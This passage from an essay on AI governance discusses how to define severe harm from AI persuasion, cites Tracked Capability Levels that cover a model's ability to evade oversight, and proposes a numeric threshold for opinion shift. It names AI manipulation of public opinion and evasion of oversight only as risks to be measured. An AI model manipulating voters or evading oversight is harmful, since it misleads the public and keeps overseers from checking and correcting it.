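The definition of severity is open to dispute. A company that counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses may not classify a stolen election as severe, though most people would consider it serious. The European code's stated aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law, which makes it much easier to count manipulation as a systemic risk. The disagreement is partly about values, so better persuasion experiments will not resolve it.

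A threshold does not have to block a release. In April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, with responses proportionate to the risk. So far they cover weapons and a model's ability to evade oversight, and Google may add others.

A numerical threshold would suit influence well. A developer could commit in advance to act if a new model moved opinions by, say, 3 points more than skilled human persuaders under equal conditions. It would then publish the result, run a longer study of reach and lasting effects, and watch more closely for accounts running campaigns. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and the developer might have to revise it as evidence came in. But outsiders could check whether a model had crossed it, which they could not do if the commitment used a word like "substantially" instead.
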